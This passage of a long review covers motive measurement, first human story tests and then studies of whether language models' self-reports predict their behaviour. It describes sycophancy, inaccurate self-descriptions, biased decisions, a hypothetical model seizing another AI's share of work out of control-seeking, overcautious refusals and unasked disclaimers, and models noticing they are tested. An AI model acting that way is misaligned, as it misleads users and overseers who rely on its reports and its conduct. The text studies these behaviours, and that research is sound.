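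Schultheiss and colleagues, who defend the story test, reject Atkinson's explanation. Atkinson and Reuman treated their pictures as interchangeable because the pictures drew similar average scores. Schultheiss and colleagues reply that similar averages do not show that each person responds equally to the pictures, just as vanilla and chocolate ice cream may sell equally well without each customer liking both equally. They add that a small taste of something, such as a salted peanut, can increase the appetite for it.

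Tuerlinckx and colleagues tested the idea on stories that 1,619 Americans had told in a national survey in 1957. Each person saw six pictures, and the researchers recorded only whether each story had achievement content. In their simplest model, the chance of such content depends on T, the strength of the person's motive plus the pull of the picture:

P = e^T / (1 + e^T)

In the model of Atkinson's theory, achievement content in one story lowers T for the next. In a simulation with a strong effect of this kind, 15% of people alternated perfectly across six stories, compared with under 3% without it. This model did not fit the survey stories well. A "drop-out" model fit best. In it, a picture engages the motive only some of the time, and otherwise the story comes from something irrelevant, such as an event the writer happens to remember. If T is 1, the simple model gives a 73% chance of achievement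 content. If the picture engages the motive only 70% of the time, the chance falls to 51%. The drop-out model also fit the data for power and affiliation.

This result partly supports the critics. If a person with a strong motive sometimes writes a story unrelated to it, low consistency is a sign of real noise. This fits Murray's estimate that about 30% of stories were impersonal. The other stories can still be informative, but when a story doesn't show the motive, a researcher can't tell whether it is one of them.

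Lang's *A dynamic Thurstonian item response theory of motive expression* (2014) revived the idea that motives subside. As Lang, Chasiotis and Hofer describe the model, motives compete with one another for expression, and a motive loses strength after a writer has expressed it. Tuerlinckx and colleagues had deliberately left out competition. If motives compete, a writer with a strong need to achieve may still write a story about a ship's captain that lacks achievement content, because the writer's power motive was expressed instead.

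Lang fitted the model to data from the same 1957 survey and then ran simulations to see whether it could explain how stories predict behaviour despite low alphas. Such a model can show that low alphas are compatible with stable motives, but it can't by itself show that real writers work this way, especially when a different model of the same survey doesn't use subsidence. The question remains open, and Herzberg, Scheffer and colleagues still describe the combination of predictive power and weak reliability as a "striking paradox" in *Using Dynamic Item Response Theory and Machine Learning based on Natural Language* (2024).

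Others have changed what they count as the parts of the test. In *Measuring the Reliability of Picture Story Exercises like the TAT*, Gruber and Kreuzpointner treated the scoring manual's categories, rather than the pictures, as the parts and generally found higher consistency. This measures whether people who write about winning also write about doing things well. It will not satisfy a critic who wants to know whether another set of pictures would have ranked the same people in the same order.

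### The same pictures two weeks later

Schultheiss and colleagues explain the low alphas differently, drawing on research on children at a summer camp. One child was often aggressive when other children approached him but rarely when an adult told him off, and another child showed the opposite pattern. Each child's behavior was consistent within a given situation but not across situations. Schultheiss and colleagues tested this explanation by having 90 American students write about the same eight pictures twice, two weeks apart.

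If stories work like this, a person might reliably write about achievement for a picture of two women in a laboratory and reliably leave it out for one of trapeze artists.

| Motive | Alpha, first and second session | Total score after two weeks | Pattern across pictures after two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | .38, .43 | .39 | .21 |
| Achievement | −.02, .26 | .37 | .24 |
| Affiliation | .20, .43 | .61 | .40 |

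The last column shows how well each student's pattern of high-scoring and low-scoring pictures matched from one session to the next, after the researchers removed the differences that affected everybody. All three averages were reliably above zero, so people seem to respond to particular pictures in their own way. The total achievement score was moderately stable even though the first set of stories had no internal consistency.

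Memory might account for some of this. The instructions at the second session allowed the students to react to the pictures as they had before, because pressure to invent something new can lower the correlation. But a student who retells an old story will get the same score, whatever their motives. Tuerlinckx and colleagues wonder why permission to repeat a story should matter, since a strong motive ought to show in a new story too.

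The explanation is also a problem for anyone who wants to measure a general motive, because it implies that the total score depends on which situations the researcher happened to choose. A student who finds laboratories exciting and circuses dull will score high on pictures of laboratories and low on pictures of circuses. Retesting with the same pictures cannot detect this problem, but checking internal consistency, which alpha measures, can. This is a good reason not to dismiss alpha as irrelevant.

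### Three tests of the same implicit motives

If stories measure implicit motives, they should agree with other tests of implicit motives. Schüler, Brandstätter and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the convergent and discriminant validity of three implicit motive measures*, gave 202 students in Zurich three such tests, including the Picture Story Exercise. In the Operant Motive Test, people invent a story about each of 15 drawings but write only brief answers to four questions about the main character. In the Multi-Motive Grid, they look at 14 pictures and mark which ready-made statements fit each one.

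The researchers expected the tests to agree. The nine correlations between scores for the same motive were as follows.

| Pair of tests | Achievement | Affiliation | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture Story Exercise and Operant Motive Test | .12 | .10 | .15 |
| Picture Story Exercise and Multi-Motive Grid | −.12 | .14 | .09 |
| Operant Motive Test and Multi-Motive Grid | −.04 | −.02 | .06 |

Only the correlations of .14 and .15 were statistically significant. Three questionnaires that the same students filled in correlated with one another at .22 to .46, which is modest but clearly higher. Affiliation scores from the stories correlated more strongly with the students' ratings of their own affiliation goals (.17) than with affiliation scores on either of the other implicit tests. Within the grid, scores for different motives correlated at .40 to .44, so a student's score depended more on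 the test than on the motive it was supposed to measure.

The two-system view does not predict this low correlation. The alphas for achievement were .38 for the stories and .10 for the Operant Motive Test. If alpha is the right measure of reliability, noise could have reduced a true correlation of about .6 to the observed .12, so the tests may measure the same motive, but very badly. Defenders of the story test usually prefer scorer agreement as the measure of reliability, but this makes the problem worse. The estimated true correlation is then only .14, which would mean that two carefully scored tests of "the achievement motive" measure almost entirely different things.

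Defenders of the Picture Story Exercise can reply that the other two tests are at fault. Schüler and colleagues still consider it the best validated of the three, and they knew of no experiment in which arousing a motive changed scores on the grid. The grid also resembles a questionnaire because it uses ready-made statements, and it correlated with some of the questionnaires. This reply is less convincing for the Operant Motive Test, in which people write their own answers. The study was also limited because the students, 174 of whom were women, completed long surveys online, and the researchers measured no behaviour that could have shown which test was right.

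In a further analysis of the scoring rules, two scorers re-marked the picture stories of 50 students using the Operant Motive Test's manual. The new scores correlated with the old at .71 for achievement, .38 for affiliation and .26 for power, so the two sets of power scores shared only about 7% of their variation even though the stories were the same. The two tests also did not agree when scored with the same manual. The rescored stories correlated with the students' Operant Motive Test scores at .08 for achievement, −.05 for affiliation and .23 for power, none of them distinguishable from zero in so small a group.

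A "power score" therefore means little without the name of the manual. This also applies when a researcher compares the power scores of a language model's stories with findings about people.

### Matching the questionnaire to the pictures

Stories and questionnaires may also disagree because they cover different things. An ordinary questionnaire contains general statements, while a story is written in response to a particular scene. In *Are Implicit and Explicit Motive Measures Statistically Independent?*, Schultheiss, Yankova and colleagues (2009) point out that four of the 16 items in a widely used dominance questionnaire concern formal positions of authority, such as "I would like to be a judge". Some manuals for scoring stories don't count such positions as power. None of the 16 items covers giving unrequested help or stirring people's emotions, both of which Winter's manual counts as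 power.

They therefore wrote a questionnaire to match the story test. After writing stories about eight pictures, 190 students saw the same pictures again, imagined being one of the people in each, and marked 14 statements as true or false. The statements followed the categories in Winter's manual. For example, "I would try to control the other person(s)" corresponded to the category for control. If anything, the students' memory of their own stories should have increased the agreement.

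The questionnaire's correlations with the stories were .18 for power, .11 for achievement and .12 for affiliation. Only the correlation for power was significant, and the researchers suspected it was due to chance, because a joint test of all three motives found no reliable overlap. For achievement and affiliation, the pictures that drew the most motive content in the stories also drew the most agreement in the questionnaire. The students as a group therefore understood those scenes the same way in both tests, but a student who wrote more than others about achievement was hardly more likely to claim that motive in the questionnaire.

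This is good evidence that mismatched wording doesn't explain the low agreement, but the result doesn't fit the two-system view neatly. The matched questionnaire overlapped with the ordinary one overall, mainly for power, but the two correlated at only .14 for achievement and .08 for affiliation. The ordinary affiliation questionnaire agreed better with the stories, at .21. If both questionnaires measure what people believe about their own need for company, their correlation should be much higher than .08. Later attempts to match the two methods have also had mixed results, and Köllner and Schultheiss leave open whether better matching might still raise the correlation.

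### Three readings of a low correlation

A low correlation between stories and questionnaires might mean that people have two kinds of motive and each test measures one of them. It might also mean that the story test's scores are mostly noise. Or there may be a single motive that both tests measure poorly because each adds its own distortions. For example, someone who likes melodrama will write forceful characters, and someone who likes to agree will endorse statements about being in charge, regardless of their motives.

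Stories predict outcomes, which is the best evidence that they aren't mostly noise, since noise could not predict anything. But average correlations alone don't establish that stories and questionnaires measure two different motives. In Spangler's data, stories correlated with outcomes at .22, questionnaires with outcomes at .13, and stories with questionnaires at .09. A single motive could produce all three figures if it correlated at .39 with stories, .23 with questionnaires and .56 with outcomes, because .39 × .23 is .09, .39 × .56 is .22 and .23 × .56 is .13. A correlation of .56 would be surprisingly high for outcomes as varied as income and school grades, though possible.

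A single motive cannot easily explain a crossed pattern, in which stories predict one kind of behaviour and questionnaires another. If both tests measured the same motive, the better test should predict every kind of behaviour better. Experiments like Brunstein and Hoyer's, in which story scores predicted speed and questionnaire scores predicted the choice to continue, are therefore stronger evidence for the two-system view than near-zero correlations between the tests. However, there are few such experiments, and their samples are small.

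The two-system view is also compatible with some people having a correlation above zero. Thrash and Elliot argue that researchers have established the difference between the two kinds of motive well enough, and that insisting on strict independence may now be unhelpful. They looked for conditions under which people's stories and self-descriptions agree. If the correlation were .3 in half the population and zero in the other half, researchers who studied everyone together would typically find about .15 and could easily miss the half whose stories and self-descriptions agree.

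Longer tests could separate random noise from a real difference. As people write more stories, random errors cancel out, so the correlation between the two tests should rise if they measure the same motive and stay near zero if they measure unrelated ones. People soon get too tired to continue, but a researcher can collect a thousand stories from each of many language models. If the models' average story scores still disagreed with their questionnaire ratings, random variation between stories could not be the reason. The pictures or the scoring manual still could be, so the researcher would have to vary both before concluding that the models' stories and self-reports reflect different dispositions.

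## The view that a model should be judged by its conduct

Psychologists test motives largely because conduct is hard to observe. They can't follow a thousand people to work for twenty years, so they collect stories or ratings in an afternoon and use them to predict what those people will do. Most of this difficulty disappears with language models. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* describes testing 25 models on more than 2,000 situations for about $1,000 in usage fees. If conduct is this cheap to sample, one can argue that a model's stories and ratings are unnecessary. Researchers who take this view still use questionnaires, but mainly to check whether a model's description of itself matches what it does.

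### Five laboratory tasks

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave two questionnaires to 12 models, ranging from small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One covered the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and the other covered self-regulation, or control over one's own behaviour. The researchers then measured the models' behaviour in five ways, using tasks that psychologists use with people.

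| Measure | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Choose how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over, when good cards add points and a bad card costs points and ends the game |
| Stereotyping | Attach one of two social groups to each word in a list |
| Overconfidence | Answer a factual question and rate its confidence from 0 to 10 |
| Inconsistency | Rate its confidence in the same answer a second time |
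| Sycophancy | Answer a moral dilemma, then answer again after a user takes the opposite side |

Research on people suggests whether each trait should increase or decrease each behaviour. For example, extraverts take more risks and conscientious people take fewer. Han and colleagues counted how often a model's ratings and behaviour were related in the same direction as in people, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The rates for the six traits ranged from 45% for neuroticism to 62% for agreeableness, and every confidence interval included 50%.

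Even 62% is weaker evidence than it may seem. With 12 models and five measures, there are about 60 comparisons for agreeableness, and about 37 of them matched the human pattern. Sixty coin tosses produce 37 or more heads about one time in twenty, and with six traits, the chance that at least one does this well is about one in four. The comparisons also overlap, because each model's ratings are used in several of them, so they provide less evidence than 60 independent comparisons would.

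However, the human findings concern differences between people, while these percentages come from analyzing each model separately. Each analysis compared one model's ratings across 27 runs, which differed only in a bland opening instruction (such as "You are a helpful assistant"), in how much randomness the software allowed, and in chance. This is like checking whether Marta takes fewer risks on days when she circles 3 instead of 2. A model with a perfectly stable disposition could still score about 50%, because almost all the variation in its ratings would be random.

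A further experiment avoids this problem by deliberately creating a large difference. When the researchers instructed the models to be agreeable, the models rated themselves as much more agreeable but were mostly no quicker to give in to a user who disagreed with them. Instructing the models to be self-controlled likewise raised their ratings of self-regulation without reliably changing how many cards they turned over. This is better evidence that an instruction can change how a model describes itself while leaving its behaviour much the same.

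The result may not hold for newer models. Agreement with the human pattern was 43–50% for the smaller Llama and Qwen models, 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for the largest Qwen model, the only one clearly above chance. None of the 12 models was a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. The tasks were also limited samples of conduct. In the card game, the model had to reply with a single number, a format hard to distinguish from a questionnaire's.

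### Questionnaire statements turned into dilemmas

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* makes the two sides of the comparison more alike by rewriting questionnaire statements as statements about advice. It started with 260 statements on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. For example, a statement about putting oneself in the other person's shoes when upset became a recommendation that people should do so. The rewriting removes an ambiguity about whose perspective the model takes. If a user asks whether to help a friend study or get some sleep before an exam, a model that puts itself in another's shoes might think of the user and recommend sleep, or think of the friend and recommend helping. Some statements, such as one about sweating when anxious, have no equivalent in advice, and 155 remained.

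A language model then wrote 16 short dilemmas for each statement. Each ended in a choice between an action that fits the statement and one that goes against it. Three people checked every dilemma, and the researchers kept the 2,262 that all three agreed were real dilemmas and tested the statement. To see whether the checkers were paying attention, the researchers secretly paired 100 dilemmas with the wrong statements. The rejection rate rose from 8% to 87%.

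In one dilemma, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their work schedule or savings. Everyone who judged this case preferred to wait. Grok 4, a model from xAI, recommended booking at once.

The models answered each dilemma 20 times in their own words, and a scoring model classified each answer by the action it recommended. This is easier than coding a story for power, because there are only two possible actions and they are opposites. Its labels matched the researchers' on all 100 answers they checked by hand.

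For the comparison with self-report, the researchers had ten people choose between the actions in each dilemma and used only the dilemmas on which fewer than 70% of them agreed. When nearly everyone agrees, a model's choice may show only that it recognises the sensible answer. The obvious answer then masks the model's disposition, as in the case of the wrapped glass. For example, a model that usually recommends seeing the other person's side might rightly advise against it when that person's opinion is harmful, and its self-description would not be false as a result.

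All 25 models rated their own impulsiveness below 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. Models that rated themselves higher on a trait also often showed no more of it in their advice than models that rated themselves lower.

The finding about impulsiveness is striking but hard to interpret, because the two scales have no common zero point. The dilemmas were designed to split people, so a model that picks the impulsive action 55% of the time is behaving roughly like the average person. A self-rating of 3 out of 7 doesn't obviously contradict that.

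The instructions limited each answer to two sentences and required the model to recommend exactly one action, because otherwise most models said that either option could be reasonable. But an adviser who believes in thinking before acting would arguably lay out both options and leave the decision to the user. The experiment therefore ruled out the answer that might have best fitted the models' self-ratings.

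Comparing models with one another has a different weakness, which is that they often behave alike. When the researchers took one answer from each of ten models, no two from the same series, an average of at least 83% agreed on the action, even where people were evenly divided. This leaves few differences in behaviour for a questionnaire to predict, just as height would poorly predict success among basketball players who are all about two metres tall.

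A third comparison avoids both objections by looking at one model at a time. If self-report is informative, a model should act more often on the statements it endorses strongly than on those it endorses weakly. The researchers found no consistent relationship, and for several traits the reverse was true. The wording of the ratings closely matched the dilemmas, as Schultheiss and colleagues' questionnaire matched their pictures, but in both studies the two measures still did not agree. Some defenders of self-report reply that even these statements were too general.

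### Stereotypes in word lists and decisions

Research on social bias shows a sharper contrast between what a model professes and what it does. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first gave GPT-4 standard tests of bias, on which it did very well. When a question about two people didn't contain enough information to answer, GPT-4 recognised this 98% of the time instead of relying on a stereotype. It also overwhelmingly disagreed with blatantly biased statements such as "women are bad at managing people".

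The researchers then adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words as fast as they can and their reaction times reveal which ideas they connect. A model received a list of words and had to write one of two group labels after each. In one example, GPT-4 attached "girl" to five of seven humanities subjects and "boy" to five of seven sciences. The score adds the two stereotypical shares and subtracts 1:

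bias = 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43

A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means that every word follows the stereotype. GPT-4 scored 1 in another example, where it assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black". Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes.

Sorting words is barely a form of conduct, so the study also tested decisions. A model wrote short profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then suggested who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. GPT-4 tended to give the management workshop to Ben. On average, the models' decisions favoured the stereotype, though less strongly than their word lists did. Asking about one person at a time reduced the bias. GPT-4 nearly always agreed that a female student should study science, and its bias showed mainly when it had to divide two roles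 between two people.

The word lists also predicted GPT-4's decisions. Each additional point of word bias multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68, so a model with even odds at a score of 0 would discriminate about 73% of the time at a score of 1. This looks like the predictive validity that supporters of story tests want from an indirect measure, but GPT-4 did both tasks in a single conversation and may have been staying consistent with the word list it had already written. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the decisions closely mirrored the word test. They also warn against comparing the scores with human ones, and add that measuring something indirectly doesn't show whether it is conscious or unconscious.

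Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word test on newer models, with and without letting them reason before answering. The table gives average scores across 15 stereotypes.

| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
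| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude result is the cleanest because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model, whereas for GPT they had to compare two different models. Claude's bias fell by more than two-thirds when it reasoned first, so a description of its conduct is incomplete without the setting in which it occurred.

Psychologists disagree about whether the human version of the test measures a person's own attitudes or only associations that are common in their surroundings. The same doubt applies to a model that has learned from text in which men's names often appear near words about careers. Apsel and Jones therefore tried neutral words that usually appear near positive words, such as "restore", or near negative ones, such as "cause", and found that reasoning didn't reduce those associations. Reasoning doesn't seem to weaken learned associations in general, but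 it plausibly lets some models detect a stereotype that their developers trained them to avoid.

Other biases may form only once a model starts making decisions. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes models that form new biases while trying out options. A questionnaire or word list given beforehand could not detect such a bias.

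### Values in ordinary conversations

Researchers can also study conduct without a test. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) started with 700,000 conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week in February 2025. A language model picked out the 308,210 in which Claude's replies depended mainly on judgement rather than facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then labelled the values that appeared to guide the replies. For example, if a user complained that a job was a poor fit and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency".

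The researchers define a value by its visible effect on a response and make no claim about what is inside the model. They found 3,307 different values. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). Human reviewers judged that the labels fitted 98.8% of the time.

This is closer to scoring stories than to scoring a questionnaire, since a reader infers something about the writer from free text. But Winter's manual fixes the categories in advance, while the scoring model here could name any value, which makes a missing label hard to interpret. The helpfulness label was absent from three-quarters of the conversations, probably because the scoring model gave priority to other values. Its absence can't mean that Claude was unhelpful in those conversations, since Anthropic trains Claude to be helpful in nearly every reply. The reviewers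 confirmed that the labels fit well, but another reader might have chosen different ones.

The users' requests also influenced which values Claude expressed, much as the pictures in a story test influence the stories people tell. "Healthy boundaries" came up disproportionately when people asked about relationships, and Claude often repeated values that users had expressed first, such as authenticity. The totals therefore reflect both Claude and the people who used it that week. To compare Claude with another model, a researcher would have to give both the same requests.

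In return, the approach offers realism. The users wrote their messages because they wanted help, not to measure anything. Claude strongly resisted what the user wanted in only 3% of the conversations, though Huang and colleagues think its values are often clearest in such moments. An artificial test could produce many more of them, but it would lose the natural setting that made the conversations worth studying.

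### A battery of forced choices

In October 2026, Romero, Li and colleagues released test items for 28 propensities (tendencies in behaviour, as opposed to abilities) in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*. Of the tests of conduct, this one is the closest to the psychology of motives and the least tried. Its propensities include the needs for achievement, affiliation and power, taken from the 1989 paper by McClelland, Koestner and Weinberger. Achievement and power also appear as values in Schwartz's sense. Romero and colleagues list the needs and values separately because psychologists do, and say that nobody has yet shown whether the distinction holds for AI.

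Each item describes a situation with a stated goal and three possible actions. One action serves the goal, one reflects the propensity being tested, and one is wrong for an unrelated reason. In one item on cooperativeness, an AI system running a power grid faces a dangerous surge. It can save its sector by pooling capacity with a neighbour, or stay independent and lose everything. Only a system with an extreme aversion to cooperation would choose independence. Other items have lower stakes, so a milder bias can produce the wrong choice.

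Propensities run from −3 to +3, and a model should choose correctly on an item when its propensity falls within that item's range. If a model gets the power items right when their range ends at +2 and wrong when it ends at +1 or 0, its need for power is about +2. In practice, a statistical procedure finds the value that best fits all the answers.

Nobody has yet used the battery to place a model on any of these scales. GPT-4o wrote the 8,376 items, including 216 for the need for achievement and 216 for the need for power. GPT-5.1 then estimated the range for each item without seeing the intended one. The intended and estimated ranges matched exactly for 30.5% of the items and were within one level of each other at both ends for 83.2%. This shows that two language models apply the scoring instructions in roughly the same way. It is still unknown whether a model with a high score would seek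 control anywhere else.

It is also unclear what the "need for power" would be, even if the battery works. The term names an implicit motive, but the battery tests for it with a choice between listed options, a method that is better suited to explicit motives according to the 1989 theory.

### From conduct to motive

Most of these tests are nearly as artificial as a questionnaire. A language model wrote the dilemmas about Iceland and layoffs, each fits into a few sentences, and the exchange ends after one reply. A model may also recognise that it is taking a test. Advice also differs from action, since a cautious man can tell a friend to book the trip. This difference matters less for a chatbot than for a person, because giving advice is a large part of what a chatbot does and users may follow it. But anyone who wants to let a model spend a company's money would need to know whether a model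 that recommends impulsive purchases also makes them. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* tested only advice in single exchanges, and relies on other research for its expectation that such tendencies persist in longer ones.

Giving ratings and writing stories are also conduct, since everything a model does in these experiments is text. The useful way to distinguish tests is by how closely they resemble the behaviour someone wants to predict. A model that helps novelists writes stories as part of its work, so its stories are a sample of its conduct.

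Even a perfectly realistic test leaves the model's motive uncertain. Suppose a model working with another AI system on a report takes over the other's half. It might have a general tendency to seek control, or it might have inferred that the user was in a hurry, noticed errors in the other system's work, or learned in training that finished reports earn high scores. Any of these would produce the same takeover, so a researcher can't tell them apart by counting takeovers.

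A researcher can separate some of these explanations by changing the situation. If the model stops taking over when the deadline is far away, hurry was probably the reason. If it still takes over when the other system is better at the job and the report suffers, a tendency to seek control becomes more likely. Brunstein and Hoyer used the same logic when they varied two kinds of feedback independently. Romero and colleagues build it into every item by making the biased choice worse for the task. But their items can't detect a model that seeks control only when control also serves the task, because it would make no mistakes and would get the same score as a model that doesn't seek control at all.

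Supporters of the conduct view can answer that they only need to predict what the model will do, not explain why. This works as long as the new situation resembles the ones already tested. If a company gives the model a task nobody has tried before, a record of past takeovers is not enough, because the four explanations lead to different predictions. When there is no hurry, a model that was responding to a deadline will leave its partner alone, but a model that seeks control will still take over.

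## The view that specific questions yield useful self-reports

Defenders of questionnaires think ratings of statements like "I like to be in charge" predict so little because the statements mention no situation. They would instead ask a model that is about to write a report with another AI system whether it intends to leave the other system's half alone. Research on people gives them some reason for optimism. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) that people's intention to do a particular thing correlates with doing it at about .47, while a broad trait rarely correlates with any one behaviour above .20. All but one of the team had worked on *The Personality Illusion*, in which models' trait ratings failed to predict their behaviour, and they now wanted to know whether they had asked the wrong questions.

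### Trait scores that agree with one another

The best-known evidence for questionnaires concerns broad traits. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, one with 300 statements and one with 44. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits in large language models*.

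To calculate correlations for a single model, the researchers needed its answers to vary. They put one of 50 short self-descriptions before each statement, with lines such as "I like to remodel homes", and varied the wording of the instructions and the rating scale. This gave 1,250 sets of answers per model. The model saw each statement separately, so its answer to one could not influence its answer to the next.

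Models trained to follow instructions gave very consistent answers. In a version of Google's PaLM with this training, the reliability indices were mostly in the mid to high .90s. In the same-sized version without it, alpha ranged from −.55 to .67. Scores on the two questionnaires correlated at .90 on average in GPT-4o, far higher than any correlation researchers have found between two story tests in people. In the Llama 2 models without instruction training, the correlation was about zero.

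Consistent answers don't necessarily measure the intended trait, so the researchers also gave the models 11 questionnaires on related matters. Agreeable people tend to report little aggression, for example, and the larger models' answers showed the same pattern. But a model could produce this pattern just by having learned how agreeable people fill in questionnaires, so the researchers also tested the models' writing. They instructed the largest model of each family to have a trait at one of nine levels, from extremely low to extremely high, and had it write social media posts. Software then rated the personality expressed in the posts. These ratings correlated with the model's questionnaire scores at .67 on average, compared with .38 in earlier research on people.

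This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same instruction produced both the ratings and the posts. A model told to be extremely anxious will rate itself as anxious and write anxious posts. Instructing models to be extreme also spreads out their scores, which raises the correlation. The experiment shows that a questionnaire can reveal whether a persona instruction has worked, which is useful to chatbot designers, but not that a model's answers predict anything without such an instruction. Even with an instruction, the result may not extend beyond writing style, since Han and colleagues found that instructing models to be agreeable changed their ratings but mostly not their conduct.

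### How motivated are you to count to a billion?

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, asked about particular tasks instead of general traits. They gave five models 1,305 tasks, such as planning a holiday, explaining code and counting from 1 to 1 billion. Each model rated how motivated it was to do each task on a 100-point scale. When the researchers repeated the question, the two sets of ratings correlated at .88.

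The models did the tasks in separate conversations, and GPT-4o graded the results. Ratings given before a task correlated with its grade at .33, and ratings given afterwards at .41. Only the earlier ratings are predictions, because the model gave the later ones with its finished answer in view and could have been judging how well it had done.

Each model also had to choose one of two tasks and do it, without access to its earlier ratings. On average, the models picked the task they had rated higher in 57.6% of pairs. Ratings predicted choices much more strongly for some models than for others. The researchers estimate that a 10-point difference in ratings multiplied GPT-4o's odds of choosing the higher-rated task by about 3, which turns even odds into a 75% chance. For Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, the same difference raised the chance only to 55%.

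This is encouraging for defenders of self-report, because the model's answers to specific questions carried some information about what it chose in a different conversation. But the correlations could have a simpler explanation than motivation. The task list included 169 tasks that required a body and 70 that a model should refuse on legal or ethical grounds. A model that recognises such tasks will probably rate them low, avoid them when it has an alternative, and get a poor grade if it has to attempt them. To rule this out, the researchers would have to show that the correlations hold among tasks that a model can do and is allowed to do.

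Nahum and colleagues also tried to change the models' motivation directly, and the results count against treating the ratings as a measure of what drives effort. When they threatened GPT-4o with punishment, its average motivation rating rose from 82 to 96, but the average grade for its work fell from 5.8 to 5.3 out of 7 and its answers became about a quarter shorter. Telling GPT-4o that a task was meaningless lowered all three. If the rating measured a state that makes the model try harder, the threat should have improved the work. Perhaps the model rated itself as a threatened employee would when answering a manager.

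The five models were also old when the results appeared. All had come out by early 2025, and two had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to current models.

### Statements written for language models

Another possible reason trait questionnaires fail is that psychologists wrote them for people. Chatbots differ from one another in ways that human questionnaires don't cover, such as how readily they refuse harmless requests or add disclaimers nobody asked for. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about such behaviour and gave each to 25 models 30 times.

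The answers formed five stable scales, all with alphas of at least .93. The models then responded to 20 ordinary user requests, and 151 people rated a sample of the responses. On average, the models' self-reports correlated with these ratings at only .09. For caution, which the human raters judged most reliably, the correlation was −.14. The highest correlation was .40, for wordiness, but with only 25 models even that is compatible with zero. The models' ratings of their own wordiness barely predicted how many words they wrote (.12).

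Asking about things that models do is therefore not enough to make their self-reports useful. A defender could reply that "I tend to" statements are still too general, even when they are about disclaimers. However, making a question more specific can change the answer without making it more accurate. Contreras also asked about the same kinds of behaviour through short scenarios, and the models' ranking on the scenarios was unrelated to their ranking on the direct statements.

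The work also gives reason to doubt the GPT-4o grades that Nahum and colleagues used. On a scale that roughly measures being a good assistant, the models' self-reports correlated at .53 with ratings by other language models but at only .18 with ratings by people. Only one test supports this difference, and it was barely significant. If the difference is real, language models may share an idea of good assistance that shapes both their self-descriptions and their grading, and GPT-4o's grades would then make self-reports look more valid than they are.

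### Asking about the next twenty rounds

Kocielnik and colleagues made their questions far more specific. They used the theory of planned behaviour from psychology, in which people's intentions depend on their attitude to an action, whether they feel others expect it of them, and whether they think they can do it. The statements name the behaviour and the occasion. For example, in a card game like the one Han and colleagues used, a model rated a statement that included "I intend to follow a loss-averse strategy consistently" and then named the game and its 20 rounds.

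The researchers tested 11 models on the card game and on versions of three tasks from Han and colleagues, which were moral dilemmas (testing sycophancy), confidence ratings (honesty) and word sorting (implicit bias). Each questionnaire named one of two policies for the task, and the behaviour score measured how closely the model then followed that policy.

Suppose a model strongly agrees that it intends to judge dilemmas independently and mostly disagrees that it intends to defer to the user. If it then ignores the user's suggestions in every run, its behaviour score is high after the first questionnaire and low after the second, so its ratings and behaviour scores have a strong positive correlation. For most tasks, the correlation therefore mainly indicates whether a model acted on the policy it had endorsed more strongly.

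Each model did each task under 27 combinations of settings for each policy, either in the same conversation as the questionnaire or in a separate one. The table gives the average correlation within a model, using the statements about attitude for honesty and those about intention for the other tasks.

| Task | The two policies | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | Calibrate confidence, or keep it stable | .67 | .53 |
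| Sycophancy | Judge independently, or defer when uncertain | .47 | −.07 |
| Card game | Avoid losses, or seek gains | .22 | .12 |
| Implicit bias | Sort words without bias, or quickly and intuitively | −.59 | −.66 |

Within one conversation, the average correlation over the first three tasks was .40, close to the figure for people. Including the implicit bias task reduces it to .25. Kocielnik and colleagues leave that task out of the higher average because their theory covers only deliberate behaviour. They had expected no ordinary agreement on that task, and they count the negative correlation as support for the theory.

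Broad traits predicted almost nothing under the same conditions. The best average correlation for any of the three deliberate tasks was .07. Of 88 correlations between a trait and a behaviour in a single model, only three were statistically significant, fewer than expected by chance.

The comparison was uneven, however. The specific questionnaires came in two versions that named different policies, so their ratings could vary with the policy. The trait questionnaire had only one version, so a model's trait scores varied mostly at random. When the researchers repeated the trait questionnaire with the same settings, a model's openness scores from the two occasions correlated at .01. Random variation can't predict anything, so this test could hardly have favoured traits. In a fairer test, the models played 30 different characters, such as a bus driver and a former Olympic discus thrower. This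 raised the correlation between repeated openness scores to .61, but traits still predicted little.

### When the questionnaire causes the behaviour

A correlation between ratings and behaviour can arise in two ways. The two may have a shared cause, such as a tendency from training that makes the model both judge independently and describe itself as independent. Alternatively, the questionnaire may push the model towards the behaviour, which psychologists call priming.

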